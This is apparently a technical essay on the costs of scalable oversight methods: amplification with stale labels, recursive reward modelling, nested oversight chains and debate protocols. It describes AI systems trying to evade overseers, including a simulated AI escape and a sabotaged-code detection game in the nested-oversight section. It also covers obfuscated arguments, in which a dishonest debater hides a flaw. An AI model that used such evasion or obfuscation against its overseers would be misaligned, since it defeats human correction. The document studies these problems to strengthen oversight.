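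Adding GPUs to a synchronous system has diminishing returns. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) explain in *PipelineRL* that a GPU works efficiently only when it generates many answers at once, so spreading a fixed batch over more GPUs leaves each one underused. In their simulation, 44 GPUs that were kept busy generated text almost as fast as 128 GPUs that had to work through a batch together and wait for the longest answer.

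Stale answers are a problem because the current model might no longer give them. Trainers correct for this by weighting each answer by how likely the current model is to produce it, compared with the model that wrote it. If the two models differ a lot, a few answers get most of the weight. For example, four answers with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5 contain only as much usable information as about 2.3 fresh answers, by the standard formula for effective sample size:

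(1 + 1 + 1 + 5)² / (1² + 1² + 1² + 5²) = 64/28 ≈ 2.3

Asynchronous systems usually limit staleness. *DORA* (2026) sets a maximum difference between the version number of the model in training and that of the model that wrote an answer. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) enforces a similar limit by not starting new answers when generation gets too far ahead of training. A limit of zero makes the system synchronous, and a very small limit can leave generation waiting for one long answer. Earlier systems allowed answers only one or two versions old. With a training objective designed for older data, *AReaL* trained models with up to 32 billion parameters as much as 2.77 times faster than synchronous systems on the same number of GPUs, with equal or better final performance.

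Piché and colleagues measured how much lag training could tolerate. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 1,000 updates, with 1,024 answers per update. The model learned equally well from the same number of answers when the trainer made 8 or 16 updates on each set before generating more. Learning was slower and unstable with 32 updates, and it diverged with 64. PipelineRL, their asynchronous system, reached the same rewards about twice as fast as the 32-update version on 128 GPUs, although they estimated the slower method's speed partly from smaller tests.

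PipelineRL loads new parameters into the model while it is still writing an answer. The beginning of a long answer can come from parameters about 50 updates old while the end comes from recent ones, and the effective sample size stayed close to that of the 8-update version. An amplification system could load new parameters between subquestions, so that only the early calls for a label used an old X.

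The method of overlapping generation and training also affects how good the model eventually becomes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that PipelineRL did equally well with lags of 4 and 8. It consistently outperformed a method that alternated between generating answers and training on them, including in the level at which performance would eventually plateau. *GAC* (2026) reports that with moderate to large staleness, plain asynchronous training of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters was unstable and often collapsed. Its remedy is to control how the updates align with one another. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) instead limits the weights of a group of answers jointly. This outperformed the methods it was compared with, both under fixed delays and when longer answers were staler.

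Longer answers are usually staler. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model writes an answer from the lag while the finished answer waits for the trainer. Harder problems tend to have longer answers, so a system that discards the oldest data may disproportionately discard the hardest problems. Amplification could have the same bias, since questions that need the longest chains of calls would have the stalest labels.

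These results allow a rough estimate for the 69-day example. If labels take 100 minutes and can be at most 16 updates old, the trainer can make one update every 6.25 minutes, and 1,000 updates take 4.3 days. With a limit of 8 updates, they take 8.7 days. An ordinary run with five-minute updates and ten-minute answers takes 3.5 days, with a lag of two updates. The wall-clock multiplier is therefore 1.25 with the limit of 16 and 2.5 with the limit of 8, compared with about ten if every update waits.

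The multiplier still depends on the length of the chain. With 20 sequential calls per label instead of ten, the amplified run would take 8.7 or 17.4 days, while the ordinary run would still take 3.5 days. If the number and length of the calls stay the same as questions get deeper, so does the delay per update. If harder questions need more calls or longer answers, the delay grows and adding machines cannot remove it. Piché and colleagues make the same point about ordinary reinforcement learning, where, with plenty of compute, the time needed to generate an answer and get feedback from the environment limits learning speed.

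## Recursive reward modelling: how many helpers must be trained

In recursive reward modelling, helpers assist a person in judging finished work, and the judgments become a reward, whereas in amplification, copies of a model help produce the answers that the model then learns to give. The overhead of recursive reward modelling depends mostly on how many kinds of helper need their own training. If every helper is a separate model, the number of training runs grows exponentially with recursion depth. If one model can play every role, the compute may grow only in proportion to depth, provided that what the model learns from one judging task carries over to others.

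### From judgments to a reward

In the scheme Leike and colleagues proposed, the reward model scores the agent's attempts during reinforcement learning, so a person has to judge only some of them. The person keeps judging throughout the run, because agents learn to exploit a reward model that is no longer being trained.

The first agent, A1, trains on tasks that people can judge unaided. To train A2 on a harder task, a person judges A2's results with help from A1, which might summarise material or solve a subproblem. A2 then helps to judge A3, and so on. At every level, helping to judge the work must be simpler and narrower than doing it. Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent.

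### Helpers for judging a research report

Suppose the task is to write a long research report. *DeepResearch RewardBench* adopts a scoring system with four dimensions: coverage, depth of analysis, how closely the report follows the instructions, and readability. (*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on such reports.) None of the four covers whether the claims are true, which takes the most work to check. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, built a system that checks the claims in scientific papers with five helpers:

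- a literature helper, which looks for related work that the paper omits and checks that cited papers support the sentences citing them
- a theory helper, which redoes the derivations
- a code helper, which compares the published code with the description of the method
- an experiment helper, which checks that each conclusion has a fair experiment behind it
- an execution helper, which runs the code and compares the results with the reported ones

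Leaving out a helper can weaken oversight. The literature checks alone raised the share of known problems the system found by 14.6 percentage points. The damage could be worse in training because, as Leike and colleagues warn, if nobody judges an aspect, the agent may change it in an undesirable direction.

Evaluating a helper can require other helpers too. To judge whether the literature helper missed an important paper, a person might need a second helper to read fifty candidates and a third to check the summary of each one.

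### A separate model for every helper

Suppose each task needs b helpers and there are d levels of helpers below the top task. If every helper is a separate model with its own judged examples, the bottom level needs b^d training runs and all levels together need 1 + b + b² + … + b^d. With five helpers per task, the total is 6 runs at depth 1, 31 at depth 2 and 156 at depth 3.

The runs need not all be the same size. If a helper takes a fraction f of the compute of the task above it, each level takes b·f times as much compute as the level above. The total, in units of the top run, is then:

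| Depth | Runs | f = 1 | f = 1/5 | f = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 31 | 31 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 156 | 156 | 4 | 1.88 |

If each task needs b helpers, and each helper uses a fraction f of the compute of the task it serves, the overhead is a constant factor only if b·f is below 1. With five helpers, each must use less than a fifth of that task's compute. Helpers with narrow tasks and short outputs may meet this condition, but a helper that reads dozens of papers to check one paragraph probably won't.

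All the helpers can start from the same pretrained model, so only post-training has to be repeated for each one. Helper tasks also recur, which reduces the number of helpers needed. For example, checking that a source supports a sentence is the same task wherever it appears in the tree. If a tree of 156 tasks contains only 20 different kinds, 20 post-training runs are enough.

Training a separate helper for each task avoids relying on transfer between tasks. It takes more compute and more labels, because every helper needs its own set of judgments. Helpers at the same level can train in parallel, but training at each level can't start until the level below is finished.

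### One model in every role

Leike and colleagues also suggest that the agents could share parameters or be copies of one agent. There would then be only one training run, and the compute and time would depend on how much training data and how many rounds it needs.

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay by Jan Leike, reports that an early case of training GPT-3-sized models on human feedback used about 50,000 comparisons by people and 300,000 training episodes. Each episode takes about five forward passes to generate the answer and update the model, plus one for the reward model's score, which makes 1.8 million passes in all. Suppose five helpers examine both answers in every comparison. If each helper call takes one forward pass over a text as long as the answer, the helpers add 500,000 passes, for a multiplier of about 1.3. The multiplier is low because the helpers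 run only on the comparisons that people judge, while the reward model scores the training episodes. It rises to 3.8 if each helper has to read ten times as much text as the answer contains.

This covers one level. At depth 3 the model has to learn four levels of task. If each level takes as many labels and episodes as the top one, the multiplier is about 4.8. The same calculation for 156 separate helpers gives a multiplier of 165.

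The low figure of 200,000 comparisons for four levels assumes that labels for one task teach the model to do the other tasks at the same level of the recursion. If nothing transfers, the model needs 50,000 comparisons for each of the 156 tasks, or 7.8 million, and sharing parameters saves almost nothing. An agent and its helper are also more likely to have the same blind spots if they share a model than if they are trained separately.

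Recent systems for judging research reports mostly use one model. Yue and colleagues ran FactReview's helpers on a general-purpose model, GPT-5.5, and gave each a different job. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents by reinforcement learning and uses a single judge model to score each report from 0 to 4 on each criterion separately. Adding a criterion requires another call to the judge for every report, but no extra training run.

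In Hubinger's 2020 assessment, training competitiveness also depends on transfer. Reward modelling for a single task is competitive if it uses compute and data efficiently on poorly defined problems, and Hubinger thought it quite uncertain which of several rival methods would do this best. The recursive version has to train one general model on a collection of such problems. Hubinger saw two advantages. People give feedback, which may be easier to collect and more reliable than demonstrations. The agent also learns from the outcomes of long sequences of actions, so it can work out which early steps mattered. That might be hard for a model that learns only from approval of each step. Hubinger did not quantify the overhead.

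### Summarising books

OpenAI ran the largest early test. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models with 6 and 175 billion parameters to summarise novels. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. This produced a tree of summaries, usually with three levels below the top.

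People wrote and compared summaries at different levels of the tree, and reinforcement learning used a reward model trained on the comparisons. The lower summaries acted as the helpers, because they let a person judge a summary of a long stretch of text without reading the text. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and summarizing it took another hour, which together was over 50 times as long as one task in the tree. The project used about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, and the same human time would have covered at most 2,000 whole books. Comparisons were more than three times as fast to collect as demonstrations, which supports Hubinger's point about feedback.

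The best model's summaries were still much worse than human ones on average, but over 5 per cent of the model's scored 6 out of 7, and over 15 per cent scored 5.

Transfer between levels worked well. Wu and colleagues first trained different models for the two lowest levels, then found that a single model did better and used one for all levels. Training only on the first group of passages and the summary that combined them did about as well as training on the whole tree. However, every task in the tree was to summarise a text, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model that learns to check derivations also becomes better at checking citations.

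The upper levels were harder to train. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not determine why. One possible cause is that each level takes its inputs from the level below. Labellers disagreed more often when those inputs were less coherent. Extra rounds of training on the passages generally improved the summaries one level up, so a weak lower level can mean more rounds of training.

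Running the tree took a modest amount of compute. Each call processed at most 2,048 tokens, and a typical tree had about 224 calls, so summarising a book took less than four times as many tokens as the book contains. The number of calls grows in proportion to the book's length. Wu and colleagues did not distil the tree into a model that summarises a book in one call, which would have needed a much larger context window.

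### Assisted judging since then

Later work has focused on the judging step. OpenAI trained models to write critiques, and people with these critiques found 50 per cent more flaws than people without them. In his essay, Leike calls this effect surprisingly strong, since the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people, and says it made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modelling.

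In a study of 36 papers by Yue and colleagues, reviewers with FactReview's reports found 9.4 problems per paper, compared with 5.6 without them, and took 24.8 minutes instead of 95.6. A report cost about $3.20, or $14.40 if the system also ran the paper's code. At those prices, helping people make 50,000 comparisons, with two reports for each, would cost $320,000, or $1.44 million with code. Checking all 300,000 training episodes, with one report for each, would cost three times as much, so it helps to train a reward model on a smaller number of assisted judgments.

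Other tasks show smaller gains. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check court filings in cases where the defendant has not responded. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and review time fell by over 25 per cent. Assistance can also mislead reviewers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two items that all three raters working alone judged correctly and all three raters with AI help got wrong. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. In recursive reward modelling, such errors would enter the reward.

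Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested deeper recursion. A critic compares two answers to a question, a second-level critic compares two such critiques, and a third-level critic compares two of those. All the critics work from the same pair of answers, so the total effort grows slowly, to about 3, 5 and 7 times that of writing one answer at the first, second and third levels. If every critique needed its own pair of answers, the third level would take 15 times the effort of writing one answer.

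When people filled every role, accuracy on school mathematics questions rose from 66 per cent for direct answers to 83, 91 and 94 per cent at the three levels of critique. Each judgment took 14 to 15 minutes at every level. A majority vote among second-level critics with the same total effort stayed at 91 per cent, so extra effort explains little of the gain at the third level. When a model wrote the answers and lower-level critiques and a person made only the last judgment, moving from the second to the third level reduced accuracy in three of four tests. With models in every role, the critiques rarely improved much on the original answers. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and are now old, but the results give no reason to expect that adding levels will always improve accuracy enough to justify the extra effort.

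For agents that do open-ended work in production, the 2026 survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* considers it too early to rank recursive reward modelling against debate or step-by-step supervision.

### Nested oversight and the number of steps

Recursion can also run through generations of models, each overseeing the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled this as a series of contests between an overseer and a stronger system trying to evade it. They rated each side with Elo scores, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. In their model, skill at overseeing or evading stays flat until general ability reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with it, and finally levels off.

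A developer can ask a trusted model to oversee a much stronger one directly, or can divide the gap into n steps, so that each newly trusted model oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but all of them have to succeed. If skill on both sides rises one point for every point of general ability, the model gives a success probability of

P = (1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))^(−n)

Here g is the gap between the first overseer and the final system, and a is the overseer's advantage against an opponent of equal general ability. With an advantage of 400 points, the formula gives:

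| Gap g | Success with one step | Best number of steps | Success with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 2 | 58% |
| 800 | 9% | 4 | 33% |
| 1,200 | 1% | 6 | 19% |
| 1,600 | 0.1% | 8 | 11% |

The best number of steps grows in proportion to the gap, but even with that many steps, each additional 400 points of gap multiplies the chance of success by about 0.58.

Engels and colleagues estimated the skill lines for four games played by language models. With a 400-point gap and the best number of steps, the overseer succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, where guessing succeeds half the time. It succeeded 13.5 per cent of the time in Mafia, a game of finding a hidden traitor, 10.0 per cent in detecting sabotaged code and 9.4 per cent in a simulated escape by an AI. Success generally fell as the gap widened. These figures are extrapolated from single contests and assume that the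 steps are independent. The models were also prompted to deceive, which may differ from deception that arises in training.

Adding steps to the chain need not add much compute. If each model takes a third of the compute of the next, all the earlier models together take less than half as much as the final one, so the total stays below 1.5 times the final model's compute, however long the chain is. The developer may have trained most of the earlier models anyway. But the steps have to run in order, so calendar time grows with the number of steps.

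Keeping the risk constant as steps are added is harder. To succeed 90 per cent of the time with 200-point steps, an overseer needs an advantage of about 710 points for two steps and 950 for eight. The requirement grows slowly, and better helpers are one way to gain the extra 240 points. But the model has no term for compute, so it can't be used to estimate how much compute those points would require.

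In some games, extra steps do not help. Engels and colleagues found that a single step is best when the overseen system has the advantage at equal ability. In the code game, attackers improved faster than reviewers, so two steps were best only over a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps. With no advantage on either side and a 400-point gap, one step succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and training more intermediate models would lower the success rate.

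## Debate in theory: how the work of debaters and judge grows with the task

Debate replaces the helpers of recursive reward modelling with an opponent, and the judge settles only the point where the two models disagree. Researchers have proved that a judge can decide one debate with very little work, however large the task. But the debaters' work stays close to the work of solving the task only if a debater writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. If the debater gives only part of the argument, the work of finding a flaw can grow exponentially with recursion depth. These proofs don't establish how many debates a model needs in training.

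### A weak judge and unlimited debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which a proposer defends an answer and a challenger disputes it, taking turns to make short statements. The full case for an answer is a tree of every point, objection and reply, which is far too much for a judge to read. A debate is short because it follows one branch of this tree, and strong players pick the branch that decides the question.

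To find out what the game could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With one model proposing solutions, such a judge can handle questions whose solutions are quick to check. With two models taking turns, it can decide any question q in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponential time. The proposer can win exactly when

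∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

The proposer has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, it has a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge accepts.

Suppose the proposer claims that there are a certain number of primes below 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion). It also gives the count for the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the challenger points to that half. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. After 40 rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does 40 subtractions and one test instead of about a trillion tests.

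The debaters, however, need the correct counts. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps for numbers with up to n binary digits, which is a million steps for n = 40 and about 10^30 for n = 200. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computation, so it implies nothing about their overhead. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. Their hope for real debates rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they leave to experiments to test.

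### An honest debater with a limited budget

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limited the honest debater's computation but still let the dishonest one use any amount. They treat a task as a procedure of T steps, some of which call for a human judgment, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The debaters predict these judgments, while the judge can ask real people. The debate has three moves:

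1. The proposer writes out all T steps with their results.
2. The challenger points to one step that it disputes.
3. The judge checks that step alone, with at most one human judgment.

The exact theorem first assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. If a machine that can ask people questions of length l solves a problem in T steps, there is a debate protocol in which the honest debater always wins and runs in time O(T log T), while the judge runs in time O(l log T) and asks for O(1) human judgments. O(·) means at most a fixed multiple of the quantity in brackets. The protocol uses cross-examination, in which the judge can question a copy of a debater about one part of the transcript without reading the rest.

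The base-2 logarithm of T is about 20 for a million steps and 40 for a trillion. The honest debater's overhead therefore grows very slowly, though it is not strictly a constant factor.

People often disagree, so a further theorem treats each judgment as a random draw from a population. It needs a stability condition. Let O be the population that answers the questions, O′ any other population, and M^O the procedure M run with answers from O. The procedure is K-Lipschitz at O if

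sup_x |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

Here sup means the largest value over all inputs x or all questions z. If no question's chance of a "yes" changes by more than one percentage point, the whole procedure's chance of a "yes" changes by less than K points. K is small for a procedure that averages many answers. It grows with the number of answers if the procedure checks whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, because changing any one answer reverses the result.

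Under this condition, the honest debater runs in time O(K²T log T), the judge needs O(K²) human judgments, and the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that probability. The number of judgments stays constant as tasks get longer only if K also stays constant.

The constant number of human judgments may also be very large. In the published protocol, the judge settles a disputed step by drawing 192·d²·log 100 human judgments, where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1, that is about 20 million judgments, or about 330,000 hours of work at one minute each. The judge needs this many because it has to estimate a probability to within 1/600. A developer could accept a cruder estimate, but would lose the guarantee.

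### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work by Debate Query Complexity (DQC), the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. They describe a problem f by a circuit, a network of s logic gates that each combine two bits. The proposer writes down the value of every gate, and the challenger names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, then its claimed value and its two inputs:

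DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3

For a circuit of 10^12 gates, log₂ s is 39.9, so the gate's number takes 40 bits and the judge reads 43 bits in total. Squaring the circuit's size to 10^24 gates raises the total to only 83 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. They conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries regardless of the problem's complexity, but 20 is the minimum. The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit that solves the problem, and is 43 queries if a million-bit problem needs 10^12 gates.

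DQC doesn't count most of the work in a debate. The proposer must write 10^12 gate values, which would take a language model more than 300 years at one gate per token and 100 tokens a second. The judge must also know what the disputed gate does and what its inputs mean. In a legal contract, the equivalent of one bit might be whether a clause is enforceable, which could take a lawyer hours to decide. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human value judgments and debaters with limited computation as open problems.

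Another protocol in the same paper has a much shorter transcript. The debaters start at the circuit's output and take turns pointing to the input they hold responsible for a gate's value, until they reach a bit of the original question. A circuit 40 levels deep needs only 40 bits of transcript, even if it has 10^12 gates. However, an honest debater has to know which input to point to at every level.

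### Obfuscated arguments

A real model may not know which step to challenge, and it may also be unable to write out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on the doubly-efficient protocol, considers a model that solves a problem in far fewer steps than a person would need to check the solution. Suppose the model takes 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain. The full transcript then has a million steps, 1,000 times as many as the proposer's own solution, before counting any logarithmic factor. If the challenger first picks one of the 1,000 steps and the proposer explains only that one, the proposer writes 2,000 steps. With three levels of 1,000 steps each, it writes 3,000 instead of a billion.

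This recursive shortcut fails when the challenger knows that the argument is wrong but not where. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020, after it had emerged in early debate experiments. The standard example is a large number x that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that x is not prime. The proposer nevertheless claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten intervals, and asserts that none contains a factor. To find the false assertion, the challenger would have to factor x, which no known algorithm can do in a reasonable time when x is large enough.

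The challenger can only guess which interval contains the flaw. If one interval in ten contains it at every round, the challenger has a one in 10^20 chance of following it for 20 rounds. Each extra round takes the proposer a few more lines but makes the challenger's search ten times as long. The overhead of refuting a false claim therefore has no fixed limit. The same problem can arise in amplification, where a false answer may rest on subanswers that nobody can check individually.

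One proposed defence is for the challenger to multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the proposer whether a given interval contains a factor of the product. The challenger knows the answer, so it can expose a proposer that only pretends to know. According to the essay, some problems built on cryptographic hash functions do not allow such test questions. The copy might also answer that it doesn't know.

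### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for the challenger to find the flaw. The prover (formerly the proposer) splits its claim into q subclaims, and the estimator (formerly the challenger) gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and after d levels a human judgment decides the debate.

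Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1, and after another such round it is off by only 0.01. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error it exposes, so it gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

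However, an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by expressing slight doubt about every subclaim. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires the argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim rests on whether most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all of its q steps to hold, such as a mathematical proof, has ρ = q.

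The main theorem concerns problems for which the prover knows a stable way to split the claim and can answer every subclaim. On nearly all such inputs, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. For every prover, there is also an estimator of size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²)

that keeps the prover's average reward below P[correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here n is the length of the input, P[correct] is how often the prover's answer is right, η is a margin of error, and each unit of size can be a call to the prover's model. This half of the theorem holds even for unstable arguments, so the protocol rejects good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original theorem, which defined stability differently.

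The estimator can be very large. Suppose q = 4, ρ = 2, d = 10 and n = 1,000. To ensure that the prover is right at least 95 per cent of the time, the paper's follow-up theorem requires a margin of η = 0.01/ρ^(d+1). The formula then gives a size of about 7 × 10^19, ignoring an unstated constant, while the full tree has only about a million leaves. With this margin, the estimator's size grows with depth as ρ^(2d) and the tree grows as q^d, so the protocol can beat an exhaustive search only if ρ² is less than q. A larger q makes this condition easier to meet but increases the factor 2^(3q), which is already about a billion for q = 10.

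A trained estimator might need far less computation than this upper bound. But the proof's method for constructing the estimator needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody can use it on a hard problem. The theorem proves that a good estimator exists but does not show that training would find one.

### The best possible protocol for stable arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. At each level, the proposer splits its claim and answers every subclaim. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, a number equivalent to ρ. If this sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues there until a human judgment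 settles the last one.

Suppose a claim depends on whether most of 99 papers support it, and the proposer falsely asserts that 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong, so a challenger who picks one at random finds an error at least a quarter of the time. If the proposer instead asserts that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn the result, and the challenger wins by pointing this out. The challenger doesn't need to know which papers are the problem in either case.

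With d levels, one run of the protocol catches a false answer with probability at least ρ^(−d). For ρ = 4 and 99 subclaims per split, this gives:

| Levels | Leaves in the full tree | Minimum chance of catching a false answer in one run | Runs for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |
| 10 | 9 × 10^19 | 1 in 1 million | 3.1 million |

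The protocol takes far less work than searching the tree, but the number of runs still grows exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues prove that exponential growth is unavoidable if debaters and judge can learn about human judgment only by asking questions and seeing the answers. A checker that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d answers, where d is the depth. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, a checker that is right 95 per cent of the time needs more than 900,000. This total includes answers to questions that the challenger asks for itself. If the challenger can predict people's answers, as doubly-efficient debate assumes, machines would do most of the extra work.

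Recursive debate therefore has a constant-factor overhead in depth only if ρ is 1 or approaches 1 at deeper levels. Otherwise the overhead compounds, even for very robust arguments. If a claim has eleven supporting subclaims and any two of them are enough to establish it, ρ is 1.1, and after 50 levels a single run might have only a 1 in 117 chance of catching a false answer.

Li and colleagues' guarantee is stronger than that of prover–estimator debate because it applies to each question instead of to an average over questions, and because honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the opponent does. They expect training to be more stable when honesty is the best strategy in every case. In prover–estimator debate, the best estimator depends on the prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover. With five estimator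 updates per prover update and two models of the same size, training makes six updates for every one in ordinary training.

For some stable tasks, a second debater may be unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, designed protocols in which a single model proves its answer to the judge. One needs O(1/ε) human judgments, or on the order of 100 when ε is 1 per cent, if changing a fraction ε of the human answers would not change the result. The task must be a procedure fixed in advance, and the guarantee assumes that a cheating model has limited computation. Earlier work had shown that no such protocol can cover every unstable procedure. The theorem requires only that the model run in polynomial time, so producing the proof could take more compute than the second debater would have.

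### How many debates does training take?

The doubly-efficient theorem limits the number of human judgments in each debate, and the total for training is that number multiplied by the number of debates. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would settle on honest play, but didn't prove it.

A model learns little from debates in which nobody finds its mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if a challenger picks at random among q subclaims at each of d levels, training needs about q^d debates before the challenger first catches a flaw, compared with O(ρ^d) in their protocol. An early human-feedback run that Leike described used 300,000 training episodes. In that many debates, at the table's values for five levels, a proposer that always gave false answers might lose only about 290.

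In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues study the number of mistakes directly. Questions arrive one at a time, the proposer answers, the two models debate, and they see only the judge's verdict. They do not know which rule the judge uses, only a set of rules it might be using. A mistake is a wrong answer by the proposer, whether or not the judge notices.

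The paper defines a debate learning dimension, the largest number of mistakes that a worst-case sequence of questions and verdicts can force. When debaters cooperate to learn the judge's rule and do not choose at random, the best possible limit on mistakes equals this dimension. The dimension depends on the set of possible rules and the length of the debate, so it can be large or even infinite when a debate takes very little work to judge. If it is infinite, no finite limit on mistakes can be guaranteed.

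Opposed debaters can do worse. In one example, the proposer answers a single question with two possible answers and chooses between two arguments. The first argument leads the judge to the correct answer, while the second makes the verdict depend entirely on the challenger's reply. A challenger that minimises its worst-case losses has no reason to prefer any reply, because a proposer with the right answer and the first argument could beat all of them. It may therefore keep giving replies that let a wrong answer win. With probability 1/4, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument and never changes, so the expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at least T/4. If the challenger instead minimises its regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided, the expected number is at most 1.5.

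Minimising regret does not always solve the problem. In another example, debaters that do so can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues constructed both examples for their proofs, so they show what can go wrong rather than what usually happens. A pretrained language model also starts with a lot of knowledge about how people judge, which should narrow the set of possible rules. But the examples rule out any general guarantee that debates requiring little work will also require little training.

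Errors by the judge increase the work further. Most theorems about debate assume that the full procedure would give a safe answer if people made every judgment in it. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes letting the challenger overrule the human answer on up to a fraction ε of questions, so that the proposer wins only with an argument that still holds after those changes. This protects against some errors, but it also rejects more correct arguments, and it is unclear how to measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. Irving suggests raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks and then lowering it slightly.

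Lechner and colleagues calculate how judging errors affect learning, again for cooperating debaters. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts and the dimension is d, then for some sets of rules every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to kd, and a randomised method makes at most 16kd on average. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from k errors, the total is k plus a term that grows more slowly than k. If a judge is wrong 1,000 times in a million debates and both dimensions are 50, the standard learner's error rate would be close to the judge's 0.1 per cent, but the debaters' could be around 5 per cent if the unstated constant of proportionality is near 1.

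## Debate in practice: what training two players costs

Debate training takes a lot of compute mainly because it needs more training steps; each step takes only slightly more computation. The best evidence is an experiment Google DeepMind reported in August 2026. It did not measure an overhead multiplier, but we can estimate one from its design. Training runs like this one are the only evidence of how many debates a model needs, because the theorems about debate don't cover that.

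### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model grades the attempts.) The same model was both solver and critic. As the solver, it reasoned in private and then wrote a solution. As the critic, it read the solution and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

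The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It judged every debate eight times, and each player's reward was its share of the votes. If the solver won six votes, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The judge could solve about 66 per cent of the problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

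Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two kinds of single-player training. In the first, the baseline, the same judge graded solutions without seeing a critique. In the second, a program checked the final answers, which gives an approximate upper limit.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

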